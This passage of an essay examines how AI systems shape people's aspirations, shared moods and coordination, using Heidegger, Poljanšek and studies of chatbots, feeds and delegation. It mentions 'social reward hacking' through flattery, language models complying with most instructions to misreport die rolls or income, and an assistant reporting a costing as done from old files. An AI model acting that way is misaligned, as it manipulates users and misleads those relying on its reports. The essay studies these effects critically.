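People also rely on stories and pictures to imagine how they might live. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, borrow the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment allows a particular creature to do. Most adults can climb a flight of stairs, for example, but someone in a wheelchair can't. Fazelpour and Magnani call it an aspirational affordance when a film or an advertisement makes a certain life seem attainable to a viewer. The same picture can leave another viewer unmoved, so nobody can work out its effect from the picture alone.

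They call it aspirational harm when the available stories and images make it harder for people to imagine lives that are open to them. If AI systems keep showing women in nurturing roles, the pictures together may make it harder for a woman to imagine herself in any other role, even though each one may be respectful and statistically typical. Or suppose Ines asks a chatbot to describe her life in five years, and every version has her either promoted or exhausted. She may never think of working three days a week and having her father live downstairs.

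Films and novels have always influenced people in this way, but Fazelpour and Magnani think AI needs special scrutiny. Its influence may be stronger and less public than that of films and novels, because a chatbot adapts to each user and talks to her in private, whereas anyone can criticise an advertisement that the whole town has seen. The evidence that AI's influence is stronger is mixed, since tailoring the conversation to the person added little in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The concern that its influence is less public doesn't depend on tailoring and seems sounder.

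They also call the influence ecological because it changes the setting in which people produce culture. Scriptwriters, advertisers and fashion designers use AI too, so patterns in its output can reach people who have never used a chatbot. AI may give each professional more ideas while the range of ideas across the industry shrinks, as happened with Doshi and Hauser's stories.

Finally, a few companies control most of the systems, so a quirk of a dominant model can spread wherever it is used. When many studios and publishers compete, people who see an odd ideal in one place can see alternatives elsewhere. More competition among AI companies might not be enough to provide such alternatives. Röttger and colleagues tested models from three companies and found no case where two of them distorted writing in significantly opposite directions.

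In 2022, Iranian schoolgirls joined protests against the compulsory hijab and other restrictions. For one of their cases, Fazelpour and Magnani asked DALL-E, an image generator, to show Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The system expanded the request into a longer description before drawing anything. The results featured drones, holographic tablets and eco-friendly buildings, and in one description the girls wore hijabs with interactive displays. The results showed more advanced technology but kept the social rules that the schoolgirls were protesting against.

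Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test and don't claim to know the cause. It could be the training data, the preferences of the people who helped train the system, or safeguards that treat political change as riskier than new gadgets. Nothing in the request was about politics, either, and a picture of bareheaded girls would also have been a political prediction. Still, the case shows how much a default can settle, since a user who asks only for a picture of the future gets one in which the law on dress has survived.

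The test doesn't show that such pictures narrow anyone's hopes. Fazelpour and Magnani cite older research on how media images influence ideals of beauty and leadership, and leave measuring AI's effect to future work. A girl who marched in 2022 would probably think the picture was wrong. An effect seems more likely among girls who have never considered that school could be different. They would be hard to study, because asking them about it would suggest the idea.

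## Shared moods: how AI can affect what seems worth doing

People can know that something is possible and still see no point in trying it. Suppose Ines's firm has cancelled two of her team's projects in a year. At a meeting, her colleague Tomas proposes a third. Nobody argues against it. Someone says it might be worth a look at some point, and they move on. Two years earlier, they would have argued over who got to work on the same proposal with the same budget. They still have the same idea of a good project, but they have become resigned, so the proposal seems pointless to them before they have read it.

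### How a mood shows what matters

Moods are central to Heidegger's account of care. In *Being-in as Such*, a chapter of *Being and Time*, he argues that a mood discloses the world to people before they know or decide anything about it. His example is fear. Someone who couldn't feel fear might notice that a staircase is steep, but she wouldn't find it threatening. Similarly, Tomas's proposal can attract his colleagues only if their mood leaves them open to new work.

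Elpidorou and Freeman, in *Affectivity in Heidegger I*, explain that a mood in this sense shows people the situation they are stuck with, their world as a whole, and what matters in it. The team would have felt resigned about any proposal that Monday, not just Tomas's. This mood also makes some things matter more, such as leaving on time. People rarely notice a mood while they are in it, so the team would probably say the proposal was weak.

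Many psychologists would instead describe a mood as an inner state that biases how people judge what they see. Both descriptions predict the same silence at the meeting, but they differ on whether the team could look at the proposal neutrally. Heidegger thinks people are always in some mood, and that even indifference is one. He accepts that they can and should master their moods, but says they do so "by way of a counter-mood". On his view, a better spreadsheet would help Tomas only if it made somebody curious.

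Heidegger also says that in a bad mood people become blind to their surroundings, so the team may be missing a good project. But a firm that has cancelled two projects may well cancel a third, in which case the resigned colleagues see their situation more clearly than Tomas does. Heidegger offers no test for telling whether a mood is hiding something or showing it accurately. So an AI system that cheered the team up would change what seemed worth doing, without necessarily helping anyone judge it better.

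### Atmospheres

Heidegger compared moods to atmospheres, and later philosophers developed the comparison. *Emotions outside the box* (Schmitz, Müllan and Slaby, 2011) presents Hermann Schmitz's view that emotions exist in the space between people rather than inside their heads. *The Phenomenology of Affectivity* (Fuchs, 2013) similarly describes affects as connecting body, self and world, and treats atmospheres and moods as separate topics. The separation makes sense because a cheerful person can walk into a room and sense the sadness of three people in the corner without becoming sad. Tomas, just back from holiday, might likewise sense the resignation in the meeting without sharing it.

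Slaby, Mühlhoff and Wüschner, in *Affective Arrangements*, introduced the term "affective arrangement" for the combination of people, objects, spaces and habits that keeps such a feeling going in a place and shapes how those present feel and act. Krueger, in *Agency and atmospheres of inclusion and exclusion*, uses the idea to explain how atmospheres open up some possibilities and close off others. He draws on Melissa Gregg's research on office workers, who felt the urgency of the office at home through their phones. They answered messages at weekends more out of loyalty to close colleagues than to the company.

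In Ines's team, the arrangement might include two empty desks, a manager who sighs before reading out the agenda, and an AI assistant that takes the minutes. If the assistant writes that the team "agreed to revisit the proposal when capacity allows", it records an awkward silence as a decision, and the next person with an idea will read that first. The assistant contributes to the team's resignation, as the empty desks do, but it also puts that resignation into words.

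*Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (2025) cites a 2002 study by Sigal Barsade, who found that group members catch one another's moods. Good moods improved collaboration and bad ones made conflict worse.

### Using a background and altering it

In his 2026 article *Pulling Our Strings*, the philosopher Tom Poljanšek objects that Schmitz and others treat atmospheres too much as if they were simply there for everyone. What a person senses depends on her "background", the mostly unnoticed habits and associations through which she experiences a situation. Distant snow looks cold to people who have touched snow, and a beach brings cocktails and holidays to mind for people who have learned to connect them. Someone new to Ines's firm might find the Monday meeting merely calm.

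Poljanšek distinguishes two ways of exploiting a background, using the example of a DJ. A good DJ reads the crowd and picks a record that will work that night. Over the years, the DJ also teaches an audience to enjoy rhythms that would once have sounded like noise.

He calls the first kind of influence "background hijacking" when an AI system exerts it without people's consent. It uses associations that people already have. For an example of advertising that relied on an existing insecurity, he cites the former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams, who writes that the company tracked when girls aged 13 to 17 deleted selfies so that a beauty brand could show them an advertisement at that moment.

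"Background entrapment" gradually changes the associations themselves. One of Poljanšek's examples is a cheerful person who becomes darker or more insecure because of a steady supply of targeted content. If a chatbot learned that Ines is worn out on Tuesday evenings and chose that time to suggest paid care for her father, that would be hijacking. But if a year of conversations about how draining her visits are left her tired as soon as she saw her father's name on her phone, her background would have changed, and the visits would seem like a burden even without the chatbot.

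The argument is conceptual. Poljanšek reports no experiment of his own, and the research he cites on content platforms mainly shows that some companies now try to keep users for longer. They could do this by changing what people enjoy or by getting better at finding what people already enjoy. The word "entrapment" suggests that someone set a trap, but a chatbot could change Ines's associations without anyone planning it. Backgrounds also change for the better, as when a nurse learns to see at a glance that a patient is in pain.

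Poljanšek's claim that current AI ethics concentrates on hijacking and misses entrapment is only partly right. In *Mind Invasion*, Slaby (2016) described something very similar in offices. An intern learns how to joke with directors and which feelings to hide, and a few years later the company's way of being enthusiastic comes naturally to her. Slaby calls this "mind invasion" when it goes against her earlier outlook and harms her in the long run. *Interpersonal and Collective Affective Niche Construction* took up his critique in discussing social media. In *Mind invasion*, Stephan and Walter extend the idea from dealings between two people to whole nations, online and offline.

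Other work deals directly with AI. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* asks what happens when the "other" who shapes someone's self-image is a machine. *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) blames companies that profit from people's social difficulties. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues warn that habitual use can reshape a person's emotional baseline. Poljanšek cites a 2023 paper on long-term manipulation and acknowledges that Shoshana Zuboff's account of conditioning is related to his idea.

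He adds a focus on how things look at first glance, before a person has a belief or an emotion she could name. Ethicists have written less about this, and it is much harder to measure than loneliness or opinions.

### Early evidence from feeds and suggested replies

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in a friend. The experiment became notorious mainly because Facebook hadn't asked people for consent.

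The researchers used word counts to measure mood, but people may write less cheerfully in a gloomy feed because cheerfulness seems out of place there, whatever they feel. The study is therefore weak evidence about moods, though it shows that a company can slightly change the tone of what a very large number of people write.

In 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues reported experiments in which pairs of people discussed a policy question by text message, some of them with Google's suggested replies. Those with suggestions sent about 10% more messages a minute and used more positive language. People rated partners who used the suggestions as more cooperative, but rated partners lower if they suspected them of using AI. When the researchers varied the suggestions, positive ones led to a more positive tone in the conversation than negative ones did. The AI affected how two people got on without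 being a named participant in their conversation.

### Four weeks of chatbot use

Later trials followed people for longer. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

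On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for more minutes a day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. The coefficient was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

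The assigned topics give better evidence about cause. People given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Thinking about people they were grateful for may have reminded them that those people weren't there. The two voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but not among heavy users. This result also depends on adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves increased.

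All these differences were small compared with how much participants already differed at the start. Their loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness four weeks later. A few minutes of conversation a day evidently didn't greatly change how most participants felt about their lives.

### Models that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner much more precisely. They trained a direction, v, in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. A model that does this jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in the user's life. If h is the model's activity at some point while it writes, the altered model continues from

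h + λv

where λ is a number the researchers choose. At +1 the model was very warm and at −1 it was cold and formal. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to about 0.28, so the range includes the manner of ordinary products.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed government policy. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage.

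Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and their sadness grew with every version, but faster with the warmer ones. The ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Attachment and appeal both peaked at moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues describe the contrast between attachment and appeal as a gap between "wanting" an experience and "liking" it, a distinction that researchers also use to explain addiction.

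Wanting something more while enjoying it less isn't always a bad sign. Ines probably enjoys her father's company less than she did ten years ago but is more attached to him. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about long relationships, where novelty fades as attachment deepens. They are worried because participants' sense that the AI understood them also declined, and fell fastest with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use also had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health.

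Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They could have been attached to it, or felt the mild regret people feel when any daily routine ends. The difference between the warm and cold versions suggests that attachment explains at least part of the increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how much the chatbot matters to someone, but weaker evidence about whether that person's friends or work come to matter less.

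### Feeling something for a chatbot called Day

Interviews can show what such feelings are like. In Yun, Taranova and colleagues' *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), people chatted for a month with a humanlike chatbot called Day. Participants felt guilty after taunting it, relieved when it set limits, and uneasy when it remembered too much. One woman had built a warm rapport with Day in Italian. When a technical fault wiped its memory and changed its gender, she felt she had lost her "bestie".

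All 22 participants knew that Day was artificial, but 11 said it had its own agenda. At the end, the researchers showed participants the conversational goals and user profiles that Day had been working from. Participants reinterpreted what had happened but still said things like "Day wanted depth". Yun and colleagues conclude that knowledge doesn't simply overwrite experience, which fits Heidegger's view that a mood can persist whatever a person believes. The guilt and unease are better evidence for this than the way participants spoke, which wouldn't be enough by itself because people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

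In a related study with the same chatbot, 20 participants compared their Schwartz questionnaire results with a portrait of their values that an AI had inferred from their chats. Five preferred the AI's portrait. Some found its reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves, though several noticed themselves doing it. People who feel at ease with a chatbot may be more willing to accept what it tells them about themselves, but the study didn't test whether feeling at ease made participants more accepting.

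### AI in group chats

The trials so far paired one person with one chatbot, but the resignation in Ines's team is a mood shared by a group. Research on AI in groups is recent and mostly covers topics other than mood. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), for example, placed AI agents among 127 people recruited at Chinese universities, but it examined how groups agree on a description, not how they feel.

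*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an AI agent called Liv that joined nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with fifteen to twenty members in total. Liv answered questions, gave opinions and sometimes spoke up unasked. One member insisted that it was "still a bot" but agreed that it was "one of us", and predicted that the group would certainly notice if it left. Three of the twelve people interviewed later built their own agents. The paper calls this "parasocial contagion", but friends also copy one another's choice of technology, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a mood spread.

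One interviewee thought such agents flatter people more in groups than in private. If so, an agent in Ines's team chat might go along with whatever feeling was strongest. One person's remark can't establish this, but researchers could easily test it by putting the same agent in a gloomy group and a hopeful one.

A group can also consist mostly of AI. In an experiment on emotional support, *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) compared one AI agent with a pair. A single request to a model generated both agents' replies, which the software displayed as separate messages from Agent 1 and Agent 2. People ordinarily have good reason to take a feeling more seriously when several others share it. The second agent's reply isn't an independent opinion, but someone who is upset might still feel that everyone in the chat sees things the same way.

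Denton and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI could take people out of shared moods. They point out that public grief and outrage have often moved communities to act, and that this pressure may weaken if people take their feelings to a private chatbot instead. Suppose everyone in Ines's team complains to a chatbot on Sunday night and feels better by Monday. They never find out that they are all angry about the same thing, and nobody goes to the director. This is speculation, and a good talk with a spouse could have the same effect, though a spouse may also tell someone that it is time to complain.

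### Sharing a mood or only affecting one

For Heidegger, being in a mood means that things matter to you. Tomas's colleagues share their resignation partly because they all lost something in the same cancellations. An AI system with nothing at stake can't be resigned in this sense, even if it writes gloomy minutes. It can still be part of an atmosphere, because affective arrangements include objects as well as people. Sad music, for example, helps make a funeral sad although the music feels nothing.

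Unlike music, a chatbot responds. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that chatbots mirror the emotional tone of users' messages. *How Human is AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of influence, in which people were told to express anger, blame or praise in reply to GPT-4o's first answer. Users can easily feel that a chatbot that mirrors their mood also shares it. If Ines writes a bleak message and gets a sombre, sympathetic reply, she may feel that someone is going through it with her, and write a bleaker message.

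Two friends who share a mood can do this too. But each also has a life outside the conversation, and sooner or later one of them gets hungry or bored, or remembers something funny, which often ends the mood for both. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and remarked that "the AI will never get tired". A chatbot won't change the subject out of boredom, though a developer could program it to change the subject.

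In the same paper, Kirk and colleagues argue that whether the AI feels it is in a relationship is largely irrelevant, because people are influenced by their own perception of being in one. This seems right about the immediate effect on Ines, but a mood that someone really shares can also be evidence. If Tomas is also dispirited after the second cancellation, Ines learns something about the firm.

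### From a passing mood to a lasting concern

Most moods pass without changing what people care about. Ines could spend the winter feeling that her visits are pointless and feel differently in April. A mood has a lasting effect only if something else happens during it or as it keeps returning.

She might make a decision, as she did when she messaged her brother. If the team feels resigned one Monday and turns down Tomas's proposal, he may take it to another firm, and the team won't get it back when its mood improves in May. This can happen without any change in anyone's background.

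Poljanšek supposes that a mood can also become a habit through repetition. If Ines feels tired each time she discusses her father with a chatbot, she may start to feel tired whenever she thinks of him. Or, after several months of feeling indifferent, she may decide that she was never a very devoted daughter, and that belief could outlast the indifference.

The trials measured loneliness, attachment and time spent with others, and none of the results described here shows whether participants came to see an old friend or an unfinished project differently. To detect entrapment, researchers would have to test people in an ordinary mood some time after they had stopped using the chatbot, since a lingering mood could otherwise explain the result. They could show participants everyday scenes, such as a missed call from a parent, and record what came to mind first. If people who had spent months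 with a gloomy chatbot thought of trouble more often than those who had used a cheerful one, that would be evidence of a changed background.

### Socioaffective alignment and redirecting attention

AI alignment usually means getting a system to do what its users or developers want. Kirk and colleagues object that this treats people's goals as fixed and independent of the system. They propose "socioaffective alignment", in which developers also consider how the system and its user change each other over time. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to get good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

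Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas. A system may have to choose between what a user wants now and what would help her later. It may influence her so much that her choices are no longer her own. Its company may ease her loneliness while drawing her away from other people. The framework is useful because it requires developers to evaluate how a system changes its user. It doesn't define which changes are acceptable, and Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate preference change is hard to tell from undue influence. It also covers only one user and one system, so a chatbot could handle all three dilemmas well with each of Ines's colleagues and still leave the team resigned.

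In *Affective Tools for Thought*, Liu, Buono and Bianchi-Berthouze (2026) studied people learning to mend clothes with a chatbot. Some participants fell into a spiral in which frustration led to self-doubt, which made them rush and make more mistakes. Their question changed from whether they could learn to sew to whether they were the kind of person who could. When one participant resisted, the chatbot offered easier tasks, which did not address the second question. Liu and colleagues think the chatbot should have asked what the difficulty meant to the participant, and whether the mending could be a way of exploring instead of a test.

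They call this "affective reorienting". In a related proposal, the "affective mirror", the system describes what it detects without naming an emotion, for instance that someone has slowed down and is handling the cloth differently. In the study, one participant realized they were rushing ahead instead of enjoying the work, and another began to find mending "almost meditative". Even a wrong observation from the chatbot could help, because it made a participant check for herself. These are a few reports from a small study, and the full proposals remain untested.

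The advice to describe and not diagnose has some independent support. Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that part of the disagreement over what emotion someone is showing would remain no matter how many more people gave their opinion. A system can therefore be very confident that Ines is angry without having established what her feeling means. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the feeling should have the final say on its meaning.

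Redirecting people's attention also influences them, and this could be for better or worse. If an assistant in the team chat asked what people had liked about the cancelled projects, they might give Tomas's proposal a proper reading. But if the firm chose the assistant and would prefer cheerful employees, the same question could draw them away from a justified complaint. It would be safer for the assistant to ask whether the team was turning down this proposal or had given up on the firm. If they said they had given up, they could then discuss whether they were right to.

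## Coordination: requests, promises and group norms when AI takes part

If Ines's team reads Tomas's proposal properly, someone will have to find out what it would cost, and others will have to rely on the answer. People arrange this through requests and promises. Winograd and Flores built their theory of language around these exchanges, treating talk mainly as a way to coordinate commitments and only secondarily as a way to pass on information.

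Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, describes a hospital nurse who phones the pharmacy, asks which drugs are available and orders one. Winograd focuses on the act of ordering and the conversations that follow until the patient has the drug, whereas a designer who thinks in terms of information would focus on the drug database and the rules for choosing from it.

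### A conversation for action

Winograd and Flores call such a sequence a "conversation for action". An article in Communications of the ACM describes it as a loop of four commitments between two people. Suppose Ines asks Tomas to cost his proposal by Thursday, because the director wants to see it. Her request has "conditions of satisfaction", which are whatever would count as fulfilling it. Ines wants one page covering staff, equipment and training, but she only says "a costing".

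Tomas can promise to do it, decline, or make a counter-offer. He offers Friday, because a supplier hasn't replied yet. When Ines agrees, he is committed. On Friday he sends her the page and reports that it's finished. She notices that he has left out the training costs and tells him the page isn't what she needs, so his promise is still open. He adds them, she thanks him, and the conversation is complete. Either of them could have backed out earlier, which would also have ended the conversation, but without satisfying the request.

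Much of this can happen without words. Winograd notes that silence often counts as acceptance, and that a doctor who writes a treatment on a patient's form has made a request of a nurse she may never speak to. People can also understand the conditions of satisfaction differently, so misunderstandings like the one about training are normal. Sorting them out can be useful in itself. Ines learns from the counter-offer that Tomas is stuck with a slow supplier, and he learns from her complaint that she is worried about how the director will react.

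### When two assistants do the talking

Now suppose Ines has told her AI assistant to get the proposal ready for the director. The assistant finds that the proposal has no costing and sends Tomas's assistant a request for one by Thursday. Tomas's assistant accepts, fills in a costing from last year's files and reports that it is done. Ines's assistant checks that the costing has a figure under every heading and marks the request as complete.

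The messages follow Winograd and Flores's sequence exactly, but nobody has given their word at any step. Ines wanted the proposal ready but didn't ask Tomas for anything. Tomas never promised a costing and may not know one exists. Nobody vouched for the figures when his assistant reported completion, and nobody judged them good enough for the director. If the figures are wrong, Ines can complain about the software, but she can't say Tomas broke a promise. In his 2025 talk, Rousse connects promising with trust, gratitude and resentment, and Ines has no reason to feel any of these towards Tomas over this costing.

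People can commit themselves in advance, however. Winograd points out that a manager needn't ask the staff every morning to come in, because "You're hired" covers it. Tomas could tell his colleagues that they may book two hours of his week through his assistant and that he will honour whatever it accepts. Its "yes" would then commit him, as a secretary's would, provided he took the blame when something went wrong. Rousse gives ride-sharing apps as an example of requests and promises made through software. A driver who taps "accept" has committed himself to a stranger, even though the app wrote the message.

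In his paper on enfeeblement, Rousse worries that people will make fewer requests and promises, and repair fewer breakdowns, if AI systems handle their scheduling and communication. He connects this with what Julian Jonker (2024) called the "thinning" of an organisation's "cooperative interface", roughly the arrangements through which its members deal with one another as they work. Some thinning is welcome, such as avoiding the eleven emails it can take to arrange a meeting. It is more worrying when people would have learned something from the exchange, as they did from the one about the supplier. Rousse offers no measurements, but researchers could look for thinning by asking people what their colleagues are struggling with, before and after AI assistants take over the requests between them.

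### The Coordinator and its critics

Winograd and Flores's theory led to a commercial program in the 1980s. The Coordinator, which ran on IBM personal computers, replaced the usual command for a new message with a choice of conversation types. A user who picked "Request" wrote the message in her own words and could add dates for the reply and the finished work. The recipient answered through a menu that included "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Commit-to-commit", which meant he would say by a certain date whether he accepted. The program kept lists of open promises and missing replies but did not interpret the messages, so "Noon?" could be a request between people who often had lunch together, as long as the sender labelled it as one.

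Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that this approach to labelling messages carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people in an organisation. She objected partly because labelling a message assumes that the sender's intention is already definite. Researchers who study recorded conversations have found that a speaker's intention also takes shape through the listener's response. For example, if Tomas says he could maybe look at something on Thursday and Ines answers "Great, thanks", his tentative offer may become a promise.

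Suchman's larger concern was who had chosen the labels. She drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied how teenagers called themselves "hotrodders" and judged one another's cars by their own standards instead of accepting the place adults gave them. Users of The Coordinator, by contrast, had to describe their dealings in categories that other people had designed for their improvement, and colleagues could use the program's records to hold them to account. Suchman also noted that the designers offered the program as a cure for confusion but reported most success where people already knew what authority they had. She concluded that the program reproduced the existing order.

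Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who kept his small business's money in his pocket until the business grew and he needed proper accounts. Winograd argued that large organisations similarly need shared categories for commitments, because their members can't settle everything face to face. But he conceded that the approach had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that the people who do the work must help design the categories, and that it is dangerous to believe any set of categories captures everything meaningful in a situation.

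The remaining dispute was mostly about power. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them, and that a manager's view isn't oppressive merely because it is a manager's. She objected to presenting that view as universal, because doing so hides other people's concerns. The evidence on both sides was thin. Suchman acknowledged that she had analysed the designers' writings, not the program in use, and Winograd relied largely on the designers' own experience. In field reports that Suchman cited, users took up some parts of the program and ignored others.

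The bookkeeping analogy works well for deadlines and deliveries, but less well for vague remarks. Everyone would record a payment of forty pounds the same way. But recording Tomas's "I'll try" as a promise changes what he owes, because "I'll try" is weaker than "I promise".

An AI assistant that manages tasks can now make that entry itself. The Coordinator's designers deliberately left interpretation to people, so a promise went on the list only if somebody had chosen that label. A language model can read "I could maybe look at it on Thursday" in a chat and create a task with Tomas's name and a deadline. This partly meets Suchman's objection, since people can talk as they like without a menu, but it also makes the categories harder to notice and resist. Tomas may first learn of the recorded promise when it appears as overdue on his manager's screen. If the assistant had to ask him before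 recording a commitment, he would regain the choice that the old menu gave him, though he would have one more message to answer.

### Asking for something without saying it

The Coordinator pressed people to make their requests explicit, but AI systems often let them leave a request vague. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how honestly people behave when they can give vague instructions. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by inflating the numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others delegated the reports to a simple program. About 75% of them were honest when they had to state what to report for each number rolled, such as a six for a two, compared with about 50% when they chose example data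 to train the program and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The 85% counted as dishonest include people who moved the dial a single notch from full accuracy, because the researchers treated all six other settings as at least partial cheating. A dial marked "maximize profit" may also suggest that seeking profit is allowed. However, the main results held when the researchers used the reported numbers as a continuous measure instead. People apparently find it easier to get a dishonest result when they don't have to say what they are asking for.

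In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for people and those written for machines. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully in this die task and a second task about declaring income for tax, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are now old, and current models may refuse more or less often.

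In Winograd and Flores's terms, the human agents used their right to decline. Someone whose colleague refuses to fake a figure learns that the colleague finds it wrong, and has to ask again or drop the request. Someone whose AI agent complies gets no such warning. People's values could therefore change partly because they aren't refused, though Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether delegating made anyone less honest later. After trying delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

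*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with others. Moral agents raise cooperation at first, but they also change which kinds of people do well materially. That change can make cooperative preferences rarer, until fewer people want a moral agent. This is a theoretical possibility for a population over time, with no experiment behind it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment on individuals, who behaved about as generously when a partner had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random.

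### Mediators, robots and bots

AI can also help people reach an agreement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported on the "Habermas Machine", a system from Google DeepMind. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than a professional mediator. Group members' views also tended to move closer together.

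Agreeing with a statement doesn't commit anyone to act on it. If Ines and her brother both agreed with a fair-sounding paragraph about sharing their father's care, one of them would still have to offer to look after him on Tuesdays. The paragraph might make that offer easier, or it might let them both feel they had already settled the matter.

Before language models were common, researchers had found that much simpler machines can change how people treat one another. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 153 people played a railway-building game in groups of three with a small humanoid robot. If anyone failed in a round, the whole group failed. After each of the 30 rounds, the robot made a vulnerable remark, made a neutral remark about the task, or kept silent, depending on the group. People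 in groups with the vulnerable robot spent a total of 178 minutes talking to one another, compared with 83 minutes in each of the other two conditions. They also described their groups as more positive and more fun, though not as more supportive.

A related experiment shows the need to measure more than how much people talk. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, each team had two insiders, an outsider and a robot. When the robot supported the outsider, the outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small responses, like "yeah" or "right", that encourage a speaker. They may have felt that the robot was already providing enough support. Similarly, if an AI assistant sends a kind message to every struggling colleague, teammates might become less inclined to send their own.

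Bots can also influence people who never deal with them directly. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a game in which each player had to choose a different colour from their network neighbours. They added three bots to some of the 20-person networks. Bots that were placed at central points and occasionally chose at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. A little randomness can free a group stuck in an arrangement that nobody wants to be the first to change. The bots also changed how the human players acted among themselves.

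*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested bots that intervened in people's choice of partners in a cooperation game. Cooperation usually declines over the course of such games, but here it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The bots changed whom the players dealt with, so they didn't need to persuade anyone. An AI assistant that arranges meetings has a little of the same power, since it can affect whether an employee ever talks to the one colleague who likes their idea.

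### AI agents as members of a group

People may cooperate less readily with a partner they know is a machine. Researchers call this the "machine penalty", and it can disappear when no individual's actions stand out. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a bot, which they described as either a person or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each contributed token earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to its contributor.

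Among the 236 participants in the final sample, the label made no detectable difference to how much people gave, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than five tokens. People's contributions mostly followed what they and their group had given in the previous round. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the bot was generous or selfish, and its strategy mattered little. The result probably applies better to a shared budget than to a meeting where everyone knows who said what. The bots also followed fixed rules and couldn't talk.

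*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* reports an experiment in which groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game. Players were paired at random, and both partners wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces. Each player then saw the partner's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. The researchers varied how many of the 24 players were language-model agents, which could write their own descriptions, and used software to score how similar everyone's final descriptions were.

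| AI agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
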